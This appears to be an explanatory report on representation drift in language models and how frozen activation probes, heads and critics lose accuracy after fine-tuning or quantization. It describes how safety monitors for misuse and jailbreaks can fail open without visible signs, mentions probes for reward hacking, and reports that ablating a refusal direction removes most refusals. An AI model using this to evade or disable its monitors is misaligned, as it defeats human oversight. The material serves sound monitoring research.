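# Representation drift under continued training, and what it does to probes, heads and values that read internal states

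## What reads a model's internal states, and why it is fitted to one version

Representation drift is the change in the internal states that a neural network produces for the same inputs as its training continues. These states are the intermediate results the network computes as it turns an input into an output. They depend on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, which change with every round of training. If the output is good, drift usually matters only when another component relies on the internal states, such as a detector that checks a chatbot's states for signs of misuse, or a component that scores situations as good or bad and so helps decide what a system pursues. Engineers fit such components to the states of one version of a network. The network often gets more training afterwards, while the component may stay the same.

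### Activations and directions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at each successive layer of processing. The pattern these activations form for a given input is the model's representation of that input. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, the list has 3,584 numbers at each of 28 layers.

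Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which a layer adds to the list instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the now standard view of the running total as a "residual stream". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

where h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ and F_ℓ is whatever that layer computes from the state before it. The state at layer 20 is therefore the encoded input plus everything that twenty layers have added. A detector attached at layer 20 is exposed to training anywhere below it, because a changed weight in layer 3 changes what every later layer starts from.

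A list of 3,584 numbers is also a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. A direction in that space is an arrow, which is also a list of 3,584 numbers. The dot product measures how far an activation extends along a direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, treats this idea as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

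One simple way to find a direction is to average the activations over examples that have some property and subtract the average over examples that lack it. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used this method on simple synthetic code examples and found a direction that accompanies reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. To check what the direction stood for, the researchers looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to be fast only when someone runs the speed test.

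A network does not have to use one particular direction for a concept. Inside a layer's feed-forward block, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so the individual axes there have some significance. The residual stream has no such operation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that rotating its coordinates preserves the computation if the weights around it compensate. A model and its rotated copy could then produce identical text while using different directions for "harmful request", so a direction found in one model is specific to that model's coordinates.

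A network also appears to encode more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap and a single number in an activation often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to express each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. Researchers have extracted millions of features from language models this way, and each dictionary is fitted to the activations it was trained on.

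### Probes, thresholds and error rates

A reader, or readout, is any function that takes activations as input and returns a score or a label. The commonest is the linear probe:

score = w · h + b

A probe's score is w · h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a number that shifts the result. With a toy activation of two numbers, h = (3, 1), and a probe with w = (1, −1) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. To fit a probe, researchers run labelled examples through the model, record the activations, and adjust w and b, without changing the model, until examples with the property score higher than examples without it. They then choose a threshold, and the probe flags anything that scores above it. So w, b and the threshold are all fitted to activations from one version of the model.

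Real inputs contain many tokens, which a probe has to combine. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that averaging over all tokens works badly on long prompts, where the dangerous part may be a small fraction of the text. Their better-performing variant scores each token, smooths the scores with a moving average, and takes the highest smoothed score.

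Two rates describe how well a probe performs at a given threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of real positives that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The probe's operating point is the pair of rates at the threshold in use.

AUC (also written AUROC) summarises a probe's performance across all possible thresholds as the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) measures error as 1 − AUROC. For probes trained on a million labels each to separate true from false statements, this error falls from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion weights, to 0.056 on the largest, with 72 billion.

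AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score dropped by the same amount, AUC would not change, but a fixed threshold would catch fewer positives. The difference is large in practice because deployed probes work at very low false-positive rates. Out of a million harmless requests, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 false alarms and a rate of 5% means 50,000. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore measure the area under the curve on a logarithmic scale, between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, instead of relying on ordinary AUROC.

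### Ways of training a model further

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, and developers then train it further, often many times. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training on inputs paired with the outputs they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a program or another model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

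LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, can do either while training far fewer parameters. It keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and trains a small addition, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a square matrix of 3,584 rows, an adapter of rank 16 has about 115,000 parameters to train, against 12.8 million in the matrix itself. The model's activations can change even though W does not, because they come from the sum. Developers can keep the adapter separate while the model runs or merge it permanently into the weights.

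In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. This is a form of continued training if the student starts as a copy of an existing model. A student of a different size may have a different number of values in its internal state, in which case an old probe can't read it. Some systems, such as robots and image classifiers, learn tasks one after another, typically with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks.

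In their ordinary forms, all of these methods measure success by the model's output. A fine-tuning loss compares the model's text with the desired text and has no term for the activations at, say, layer 20. Training can therefore change those activations in any way that improves the output or doesn't affect it.

Quantization stores the same weights with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16, so that the model takes less memory and costs less to run. Rounding changes every weight slightly, but unlike fine-tuning, quantization doesn't train the weights on a new objective. Duan (2026) explains in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that quantization aims to preserve the model's input–output behaviour, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. QLoRA combines the two by training a LoRA adapter on top of a model whose weights are already quantized. For anything that reads the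 model's internal states, QLoRA belongs with fine-tuning.

### Readers in use, and what happens to the network beneath them

The encoder here means the part of the network that produces the activations. Whether a reader is at risk depends largely on what its owners do with the encoder after fitting the reader.

Safety probes are the clearest example. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that read activations from a layer near the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set the threshold on a validation set by minimising a weighted mix of false positives and false negatives, weighting false positives on harmless requests most heavily. In their best setup, the probe classifies clear cases itself and passes uncertain ones, about 8% of inputs, to a full language model. The work informed the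 probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

Much of the paper concerns failures on unfamiliar inputs when the model stays the same. For example, a probe trained on short prompts does poorly on very long ones. This related problem is easy to confuse with representation drift, in which the model itself has changed and the inputs can be identical.

Anthropic's system gives its probe an even larger role. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. During a month of shadow deployment, when the system ran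 on live traffic without acting on it, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

Probes add little computation because the model computes its activations anyway. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation for the whole system at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. But the second classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe passes on, so if the probe's scores drifted downwards, the second classifier would never receive the exchanges it was there to catch. OpenAI also relies on probes, which *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring.

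Drift becomes a problem only when a company replaces one version of a model with the next, because until then neither the encoder nor the probe changes. Wu and Wei's rule for safety teams is that each new model needs its own probe, with new labels and a fresh choice of design. The number of labels needed varies a good deal. In their experiments with true and false statements, a probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best performance, while a probe on the largest needed 240.

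The need to refit a probe is obvious when a new flagship model is released, but less so after a small safety update or when a customer adds a LoRA adapter. In those cases the old probe may stay in place as a frozen reader, unchanged while the model beneath it changes. Goodfire proposes using probes to watch for reward hacking during training itself, so that developers can pause a run or repair a faulty task. The model would then be changing the whole time the probe is in use.

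A task head is a small final part of a network that turns the representation into an answer, such as the name of the object in a picture. Developers may freeze the encoder and train only the head, or train both together. Either way, the head fits the encoder when training ends. A system that learns a sequence of tasks often has one head per task on a shared encoder. When it moves on to the fifth task, the encoder keeps training, but the first four heads usually do not.

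One design from Anthropic is intermediate between a probe and a head. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues copied a model's last layer, retrained the copy to recognise requests about biological weapons, and ran it as a branch off the main model. It performed about as well as a separate classifier that costs roughly a quarter as much to run as the main model. The retrained layer still takes its input from the main model's earlier layers, so any change developers make to those layers affects it.

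Much of reinforcement learning for chatbots uses a reward model to score the chatbot's answers. A reward model is typically a language model whose last layer, the reward head, outputs a single number. Developers train the head and the encoder beneath it together on people's choices between pairs of answers, then usually freeze both while the reward model scores the chatbot during training. The reward model receives the chatbot's text but not its activations, so further training of the chatbot cannot change the reward model's internal states for a given text. That training can, however, lead the chatbot to produce kinds of text that the reward model was not trained on. Drift becomes possible if the chatbot and reward model share an encoder, or if someone puts an old reward head on an updated encoder.

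A critic, also called a value function, estimates how much reward will follow from a system's current situation. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic alongside the policy, which chooses actions, and sometimes the two share an encoder. As training changes the encoder, it also updates the critic, using new rewards to correct its estimates for situations the system still encounters. If the system stops encountering a situation, the encoder can keep changing without any new rewards from that situation to correct the critic's estimate.

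Of all these readers, the critic comes closest to what people might call a system's values, and parts like it prompt the worry that values could be read off shifting representations. A misuse probe left on an updated chatbot is more modest, but it raises the same question of what the output measures once the states the reader was fitted to have changed. After the encoder changes, both the critic and the probe still return a number in the same format and on the same nominal scale.

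## The ways a representation can change, and what each does to a fixed reader

Whether a frozen reader's output is still useful after an update depends on how the states it reads have changed. Some changes leave every score the same. Others reduce a good detector to chance performance, or preserve its ranking of inputs but make it miss almost everything it should detect at its original threshold.

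### What counts as drift

The term "representational drift" comes from neuroscience. Researchers who recorded the same neurons in animals for weeks found that the neurons' responses to an unchanged environment slowly altered, although the animals behaved as before. Building on that work, van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Learning continually with representational drift*, define drift as a change in the representation of a task without a change in performance on it. The same inputs still produce the same outputs, but the states at some layer are different at a later time. The change also has to accumulate, so a fluctuation that returns to where it started doesn't count. If performance changes, they call it learning or forgetting.

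Work on probes uses "drift" more broadly. Duan applies the term when fine-tuning changes the states but leaves the monitored information recoverable, even if the fine-tuning was meant to change the model's behaviour. Training a chatbot to refuse more requests counts as learning, not drift, under the narrow definition, but it may disrupt an existing probe just as much. This report uses "drift" in the broad sense given at the start, whether or not performance changes.

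The narrow definition helps explain why a network can cope with changes that make a probe fail. In replay, developers mix examples from old tasks into the new training. Van der Veldt and colleagues note that if the states in an early layer change, replay lets the later layers adjust to the change. A frozen probe doesn't adjust, so it can fail even when the network performs as well as before.

Small numerical differences can look like drift. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) compares one model's activations on two types of graphics processor, with identical weights. The activations matched exactly at only 1 of 17 layers, but the probe's false-positive rate changed by no more than 0.3% of its value at any layer.

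A change in the inputs can also look like drift. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set, then applied the same probes and thresholds to toxic prompts from another. The probes caught only 19% to 34% of these, although the four models had not changed. Isolating drift requires running the same stored inputs through both versions of a model. The tokens have to match too, because a new release may wrap each prompt in a different template. Shire and Kim could not separate drift from input changes in three of their updates.

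### Relocation, repurposing and erasure

In relocation, the information remains but the network encodes it in different coordinates. The earlier toy probe, with weights (1, −1) and offset −1, gave the activation (3, 1) a score of 1. If training swaps the two coordinates, the same input produces (1, 3), and the frozen probe returns 1 − 3 − 1 = −3. Swapping the probe's weights as well would restore its original score on every input.

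In repurposing, an existing feature starts responding to different inputs. A probe on that feature still measures its strength correctly, but a high reading no longer means what it used to. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes that fine-tuning often works by shifting existing features to activate in different contexts or with different intensities.

Erasure is the loss of the information itself. Even a new probe, fitted to the updated states with fresh labels, can't recover it.

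A network can lose an ability either because its output layer no longer reads the states correctly or because the states no longer hold the information it needs. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) separates the two by measuring accuracy on an old task with the network's own output layer and with a linear probe newly fitted to the layer before it. Forgetting is "shallow" if the output layer does worse than it did when the network first learned the task, but a new probe does as well as a new probe did then. It is "deep" if the new probe does worse too. Shallow forgetting is the effect of relocation on the output layer, and deep forgetting is erasure, at least of information that a linear probe can read.

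### From movement to scores

If an update adds a vector c to an activation h, a linear probe's score, w · h + b, changes by w · c. The score therefore stays the same when the activation moves perpendicular to w, which it can do in 3,583 independent directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, extend this to a set of probes and call the directions that affect none of their scores the "probe-invisible subspace".

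The size of a movement is therefore a poor guide to how much it damages a fixed reader. In one of Shire and Kim's fine-tunes on safety data, the average benign state moved by 51 units (measured in standard deviations of the coordinates) at about 88° to the probe's direction. Only about 2 units of that movement lay along the probe's direction, where it changes the score, but the share of harmful prompts above the frozen threshold still rose by 27 percentage points. A fine-tune on general instructions moved the states by 29 units at almost exactly 90°, and the share rose by only 4 points.

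A worked example makes the different kinds of movement easier to compare. Suppose a probe's scores on benign inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, or N(0, 1) for short, and its scores on harmful inputs follow N(3, 1). Its owners set the threshold at 2.33, so that it flags 1% of benign inputs. It then catches 75% of harmful ones. When two normal distributions have the same spread,

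AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where d′ is the gap between the two means divided by the spread, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent scores varies √2 times as much as either score. Here d′ = 3, so AUC is Φ(2.12), or 0.983.

| Change in the states or scores | AUC | False positives at 2.33 | True positives at 2.33 |
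|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1% | 75% |
| Every score rises by 1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |
| Rotation by 30°, equal noise in all directions | 0.967 | 1% | 61% |
| Rotation by 60°, equal noise | 0.856 | 1% | 20% |
| Rotation by 90°, equal noise | 0.5 | 1% | 1% |
| Rotation by 60° into a direction with little noise | 0.982 | under 0.001% | 5% |
| Every score halves | 0.983 | under 0.001% | 5% |
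| Each score gains independent noise with spread 1 | 0.933 | 5% | 68% |

The rotations in the table turn the states about the centre of the benign inputs. A different pivot would add a shift.

### A common shift

A shift that changes every score by the same amount preserves their order, and so the AUC, but moves some inputs across the fixed threshold. After a shift of +1, a probe set to flag 1% of benign requests flags 9.2% of them. Shire and Kim say a probe "fails closed" when its false-positive rate at least doubles, and "fails open" when the rate falls by at least half. A shift of −1 is more worrying, because the probe then misses almost two-thirds of harmful inputs and the only outward change is fewer alarms.

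Once someone notices the problem, simply moving the threshold to 3.33 or 1.33 restores the original rates exactly. The same problem occurs outside neural networks. *REDE* (2026), a study of gene-expression tests for cancer, describes diagnostic scores that kept their ranking from one group of patients to another while both classes moved across the fixed cut-off.

### Rotation

A rotation changes the direction that separates the classes. Suppose the line from the benign mean to the harmful mean has length 3 and starts out parallel to the probe's weights w. If an update turns this line by an angle θ, the probe measures only the component along w, which is 3 cos θ. With noise equal in all directions, the spread stays at 1, so d′ is also 3 cos θ. Tsatsos derives the same rule, that the probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes.

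The gap between harmful and benign scores shrinks with the cosine of the rotation angle, so it falls slowly at first. A 30° rotation leaves 87% of the gap, and a 60° rotation leaves half. At 90° the probe performs at chance, and beyond that it ranks harmful inputs below benign ones. AUC understates the early losses because it is compressed near 1. The 30° rotation lowers AUC by only 0.016, but it lowers detection at the fixed threshold by 14 percentage points.

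Real activations vary much more along some directions than along others, and this can matter more than the angle. Suppose the noise has spread 1 along the probe's direction and spread s along the other axis of the rotation. If the states turn as a rigid whole, the noise turns with them, and

d′ = 3 cos θ / √(cos²θ + s² sin²θ)

When s = 1, this reduces to the equal-noise rule. When s = 0.1, a 60° rotation halves the gap and nearly halves the noise, so d′ only falls from 3 to 2.96 and AUC hardly changes. But all the scores shrink towards zero, so the old threshold now catches 5% of harmful inputs. When s = 3, the rotation adds noise to the scores, and a 30° rotation lowers AUC to 0.856, as much as a 60° rotation does under equal noise. Tsatsos measured rotations of 17° to 35° and probes lost little or no AUC, which would fit with rotation into low-noise directions.

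A measured angle also includes sampling error, because researchers estimate each direction from a limited number of examples. In the worked example, with equal noise in each of 3,584 dimensions and 500 inputs per class, two samples from the same model would give directions about 67° apart. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) argues that a cosine between two estimated directions is uninterpretable without the sample size and geometry. One study it discusses reported that quantization preserved the refusal direction, with a cosine of 0.996, but gave no sample size.

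### Scale and spread

Multiplying every score by the same positive number acts like a shift. It preserves the order of the scores, so AUC is unchanged, but the threshold is now in the wrong place. If an update adds a random vector ε to each activation, the score becomes w · h + b + w · ε. An ε shared by all inputs is just a shift. A different ε for each input is worse, because some benign inputs then score higher than harmful ones that used to rank above them, and moving the threshold can't restore the order.

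*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulated such noise on the inputs of a toxicity classifier and reported that AUC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.5. This is weak evidence about real updates, because training moves similar inputs in similar ways, whereas the simulated noise is independent for each input. The paper also warns that its simulated drift may not resemble real drift. The noise is larger than the paper suggests, too. It describes a strength of 0.02 as 2% of the embedding's length, but its formula applies that to each of 896 coordinates, which adds up to about 60%. The paper also reports a similar collapse after adding one fixed vector to every embedding. This is hard to reconcile with the algebra, since adding the same vector everywhere should be close to a common shift, which would leave AUC almost unchanged.

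Real updates seem to combine a shift with a change of spread. Shire and Kim took each benign score x from before an update and replaced it with

μ₁ + (x − μ₀) σ₁/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. They then checked whether the transformed scores gave the false-positive rate they had observed. In 120 combinations of update and layer where the rate had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, this model came within a factor of 1.5 of the observed change in 103. A shift alone did so in 32. The model uses scores from after the update, so it explains the change and doesn't predict it. In the worked example, if the benign mean rises to 1 and the spread to 1.5, false positives reach 19%, about twice what the shift would cause by itself.

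### A general affine change

Shifts, rotations and stretches are all special cases of an affine change, h′ = Ah + c, where A is a matrix and c is a fixed vector. If A is invertible, the change loses nothing. The matching probe simply undoes it first:

w · A⁻¹(h′ − c) + b

This is a linear probe on the new states and gives every input its old score, so the change is pure relocation. A probe restricted to a few coordinates may have no such counterpart, because A can spread the information across all coordinates.

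Lee and Kondor prove that if two models of the same width give identical output scores on every input, their final-layer states differ only by an invertible affine map, provided that the states span the whole space and the output matrix has full rank. This exact result is less informative about ordinary fine-tuning, which usually changes the outputs, and about the middle layers that many probes read.

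On the new states, the frozen probe computes w · (Ah + c) + b. A probe with weights Aᵀw and offset w · c + b would have given the same output on the old states. The frozen probe may therefore track some other property reliably rather than produce noise.

### Repurposing in the same example

Repurposing can look like a shift from the scores alone. Suppose a probe reads a feature that used to respond to requests for help with weapons, and training has made the feature respond to any mention of weapons. A tenth of the benign inputs are history questions about weapons, and these now score N(3, 1), the same as the harmful inputs. All other scores stay the same. False positives rise from 1% to 8.4%, close to the 9.2% that a shift of +1 produces.

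Adjusting the threshold restores the probe's performance after the shift, but not after the repurposing. After the shift, a threshold of 3.33 returns false positives to 1% and detection to 75%. After the repurposing, the threshold has to rise to about 4.28 to bring false positives down to 1%, and the probe then catches only 10% of harmful requests. A new probe might do much better if the network still distinguishes history questions from harmful requests along some other direction.

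The boundary between the categories isn't perfectly sharp, because a network has no fixed axes for judging whether a feature has moved. The practical difference is that a single map undoes a relocation for all inputs, while repurposing changes which inputs the network groups together.

### Tests that separate the cases

The easiest test is to run stored, labelled inputs through both versions of the model and score them with the frozen reader. If AUC is unchanged but the rates at the threshold have moved, the scores have shifted or changed scale, and a new threshold may be enough. If AUC has fallen, the cause is rotation, noise, repurposing or erasure, and this test can't distinguish between them. If neither AUC nor the rates have changed, the probe still works on those inputs, though the representation may have changed.

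Refitting a probe tests whether information has been erased. If the new probe recovers the lost accuracy, the information is still there, though it may have been relocated or the old feature may have been repurposed. In Duan's experiments, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUC that frozen ones had lost. However, a new probe can also recover accuracy by picking up a superficial cue. On prompts designed to prevent this, a classifier given only the text still reached an AUC of 0.728 in Tsatsos's tests, against 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. A refitted probe should therefore be compared with a text-only classifier. If a refitted linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form it can't read. On one task about agreement between tokens, Lee and Kondor found that probes using products of activations beat linear ones by 17 to 20 percentage points of AUC.

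In the realigned reader, a map fitted on pairs of old and new activations converts the new states back to the old coordinates, and the frozen probe then reads the result. If the probe works again, that suggests relocation, since one map has worked for all the inputs. To check that the pairing mattered, Duan also tried random rotations and maps fitted on shuffled pairs, and both made the probes worse. If a refitted probe succeeds and the realigned one fails, repurposing becomes more likely, though a relocation too complicated for the map would produce the same result. A flexible map can also hide a change in the feature itself by rebuilding the old feature from information elsewhere in the network.

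All of these tests measure what an outsider can read from the states, whereas a causal intervention tests how the network uses them. Researchers either add a unit vector r to each activation h or remove that direction by replacing h with h − (r · h)r, then observe the model's behaviour. When Galichin and colleagues removed a direction built from 64 features that had become active on harmful instructions, the share of safe responses to such instructions fell from 100% to about 10%, so the chat model was using that direction to refuse. If removing a direction changes nothing, it probably doesn't drive the behaviour, even if a probe can read it accurately. To show that a feature's role has changed, researchers would also have to run the same intervention on the old model, but Galichin and colleagues intervened only on the chat model.

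## What happens to frozen probes when a language model is trained further

Researchers have tested frozen probes on many updated language models, and the results range from no measurable loss in performance to performance no better than chance. The largest updates did not cause the largest losses.

### Quantization and fine-tuning compared

The broadest benchmark, by Duan, covers two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On each model, four monitors each sort prompts into two classes. One detects harmful requests, another detects personal data, and a third separates high-stakes from low-stakes situations in synthetic text. The fourth is called a refusal monitor, but it classifies prompts rather than the model's responses. It uses XSTest, a public set of prompts in which harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process, contain the same alarming words as harmful ones.

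Each monitor is a linear probe on the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, at one of six layers. Duan fitted five copies per layer on different subsamples of the training data, froze them, and applied twelve updates to the models:

- five kinds of quantization, three of them available only for Qwen
- three LoRA adapters of rank 16, trained on general instructions, on safety data, and on rewriting text to remove personal data
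- the same three adapters merged into the weights
- a QLoRA adapter trained on safety data

Every combination of model, monitor, update, layer and copy counts as one cell, which gives 2,520 cells.

After quantization, AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 16 of 840 cells (1.9%) and never ended below 0.70, the level under which Duan considers a probe unusable. It fell by that much in 43% of cells after LoRA and 54% after QLoRA, and about 14% of cells in each group ended below 0.70. Merging an adapter into the weights made almost no difference, and nearly the same cells failed either way. The damage therefore comes from the change in the weights, not from how a company serves the adapter.

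All the fine-tuned cells come from only eight separately trained adapters, four per model, but Duan's confidence intervals treat each cell as an independent trial. The intervals therefore probably understate how much results could vary with a new adapter. When Duan trained the safety adapter from three random seeds, the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is much too large for this uncertainty to matter, but the gap between LoRA and QLoRA is less certain. The QLoRA adapter was trained only on safety data, while the LoRA figure averages over three datasets, so the difference in data could explain some of that gap.

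### Which monitors fail

The type of monitor mattered a great deal. In the table, each row covers 630 cells, a third of them from quantization.

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Cells with a fall of 0.05 or more | Cells ending below 0.70 | Approximate separation lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 28% | 31% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 4% | 12% |
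| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 4% | 12% |
| Refusal (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 0% | 8% |

These rates, which include quantized cells, understate the effect of fine-tuning because quantization had so little effect. The personal-data probes lost at least 0.05 in more than 80% of the fine-tuned cells, and the refusal probes lost that much in at most 12%.

AUC is compressed near 1, so part of the gap between monitors comes from the metric itself. For its AUC to fall by 0.05, a probe that starts at 0.993 has to lose about 35% of the separation between its classes, while one that starts at 0.848 has to lose only 19%. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for normally distributed scores to convert the median changes into lost separation. On this scale the personal-data probes are still the most fragile, but they lose about four times as much as the refusal probes, compared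 with seventeen times as much in AUC. The harmful-request and high-stakes probes lose about the same amount of separation.

The high-stakes probes' median AUC fell by only 0.014, but the share of positives they caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

Mostly the same probes seem to be vulnerable whatever the type of update. Duan trained a predictor on facts available before the update, such as the monitor, the layer and how widely the probe separated its classes on the old model. For a type of update left out of its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, against 0.58 for the best table of past averages. Its advantage was smaller on a model left out of training (0.67 against 0.64), but the benchmark has only two models, which left just one to train on.

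### Whether the information survives

Duan refitted probes in 42 cells and recovered nearly all of the lost AUC, which suggested that the information they read had moved. In a larger test of 216 cells, Duan tried to repair the old probes instead. Of these cells, 111 had degraded enough to need repair, and a realignment map fitted without labels repaired all of them. Duan leniently counts a probe as repaired if the map recovers at least half of the lost AUC or brings the AUC above 0.70, but the reported results were much better than that. Personal-data probes returned to AUCs between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and harmful-request probes to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951.

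*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a more extreme case of the same pattern. Probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training in all three runs. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations restored their original performance in all nine cases where Dingeto tried it.

These results probably describe very small models. The appendix that reports them doesn't name the model, but the number of runs matches the paper's test models. Those have 8 layers, represent each token with 256 numbers, and are trained on 120,000 stories built from templates. The nine cases appear to be three later checkpoints and six pairs of models trained separately from different random starting points. If so, only three of the nine involve drift within one model.

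Dingeto also restricted the map to find out what kind of change it had to undo. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Corrections of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost nothing, but a non-rotational correction of rank 16 to 64 recovered nearly all of it. So the change also included stretching or shearing along a few dozen directions. This analysis covers three cases, only one of which is a later checkpoint of the same model.

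In another of Dingeto's experiments, the information itself faded. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million weights, with an extra objective that made its states show whether each of 64 chosen words had appeared in the recent text. New probes then detected those words with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. Dingeto removed the extra objective and continued training on ordinary text, fitting new probes at each stage. Their AUC dropped to between 0.83 and 0.85 after 250 steps and to about 0.80 after 2,000, close to the level for a model never trained with the extra objective.

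Probes for words outside the chosen set stayed at about 0.80 throughout. The extra information about the chosen words was likely lost because predicting text never required it, so nothing preserved it once the objective was gone. The experiment used one model and one run per condition, but it is a reason not to assume that a refitted probe will always succeed, particularly when developers have trained a property into the states just so that a probe can read it.

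### From a base model to its successors

A base model has only learned to predict text. Turning it into a chat model or a reasoning model takes much more training than fitting a small adapter, so it might degrade old probes more. Tsatsos tested this on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights, each with two successors: the developer's own chat model, and a reasoning model made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek-R1. Tsatsos trained the probes to separate safe from unsafe XSTest prompts and always tested them on kinds of prompt that were not in their training data.

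| Base model | AUC on the base model | Change on the reasoning model | Rotation | Change on the chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 35° | −0.006 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35° | +0.017 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31° | +0.027 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 31° | +0.006 | 17° |

The rotation is the angle between the old and new "safety direction", which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated properties, such as prompt length. The fine-tuning that produced the reasoning models rotated these by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

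The frozen probes' AUC changed little, but it was 0.006 to 0.033 below that of probes newly fitted to each successor. The new probes did better on every successor than the frozen probes had done on the base model, so the classes had become easier to separate. A frozen probe can therefore keep its former AUC while missing an improvement that a new probe would pick up.

The estimates are also less precise than they appear in the table. For the reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the confidence interval includes losses as large as 0.045, and Tsatsos notes that the intervals are too narrow because the test rounds share most of their training prompts. So a loss close to Duan's 0.05 cut-off is possible in that family. But on a second set of about 2,000 prompts from other sources, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053 across all eight successors, so it is unlikely that a large loss went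 unnoticed in every family.

Tsatsos also looked at checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning, but they had barely changed. The average cosine similarity between their activations and the base model's was at least 0.9998, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. As Tsatsos points out, checkpoints that have barely changed can't be used to test whether a probe survives change, so these results are not evidence that probes withstand reinforcement learning in general.

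Probes for truth also carry over well. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, fitted probes on five sets of true and false statements and tested them on a sixth, rotating through all six. On the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, probes fitted to the base model were between 2.3 percentage points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than probes fitted to the chat version. The results for Mistral-7B were similar.

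Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, followed Olmo 3 7B through 39 checkpoints, from random initial weights to the finished chat model. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts changed most between the base model and the first fine-tuned version. Directions taken from about step 80,000 of the first training stage onwards still separated the two classes in the finished model. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked for the rest of pretraining but deteriorated after fine-tuning.

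Maruyama and Pace warn that such scores can be misleading. On their standard test set, even directions from the randomly initialised model had a very high AUC, because the harmful and harmless prompts used different words and a linear direction can pick up that difference from almost any network. A probe that relies on word cues may therefore appear durable without tracking harmfulness. XSTest reduces this problem because its most alarming words appear in both classes.

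### Reading a direction and steering with it

Du and colleagues got a very different result for refusal than for truth. In each version of Llama-3.1-8B, they computed the direction from harmless to harmful prompts, at the layer and token position where it affected refusals most. The chat model normally refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own direction from the activations cut this to 1%, while removing the base model's direction lowered it only to 95%. On harmless requests, adding the chat model's own direction made it refuse all of them, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8%.

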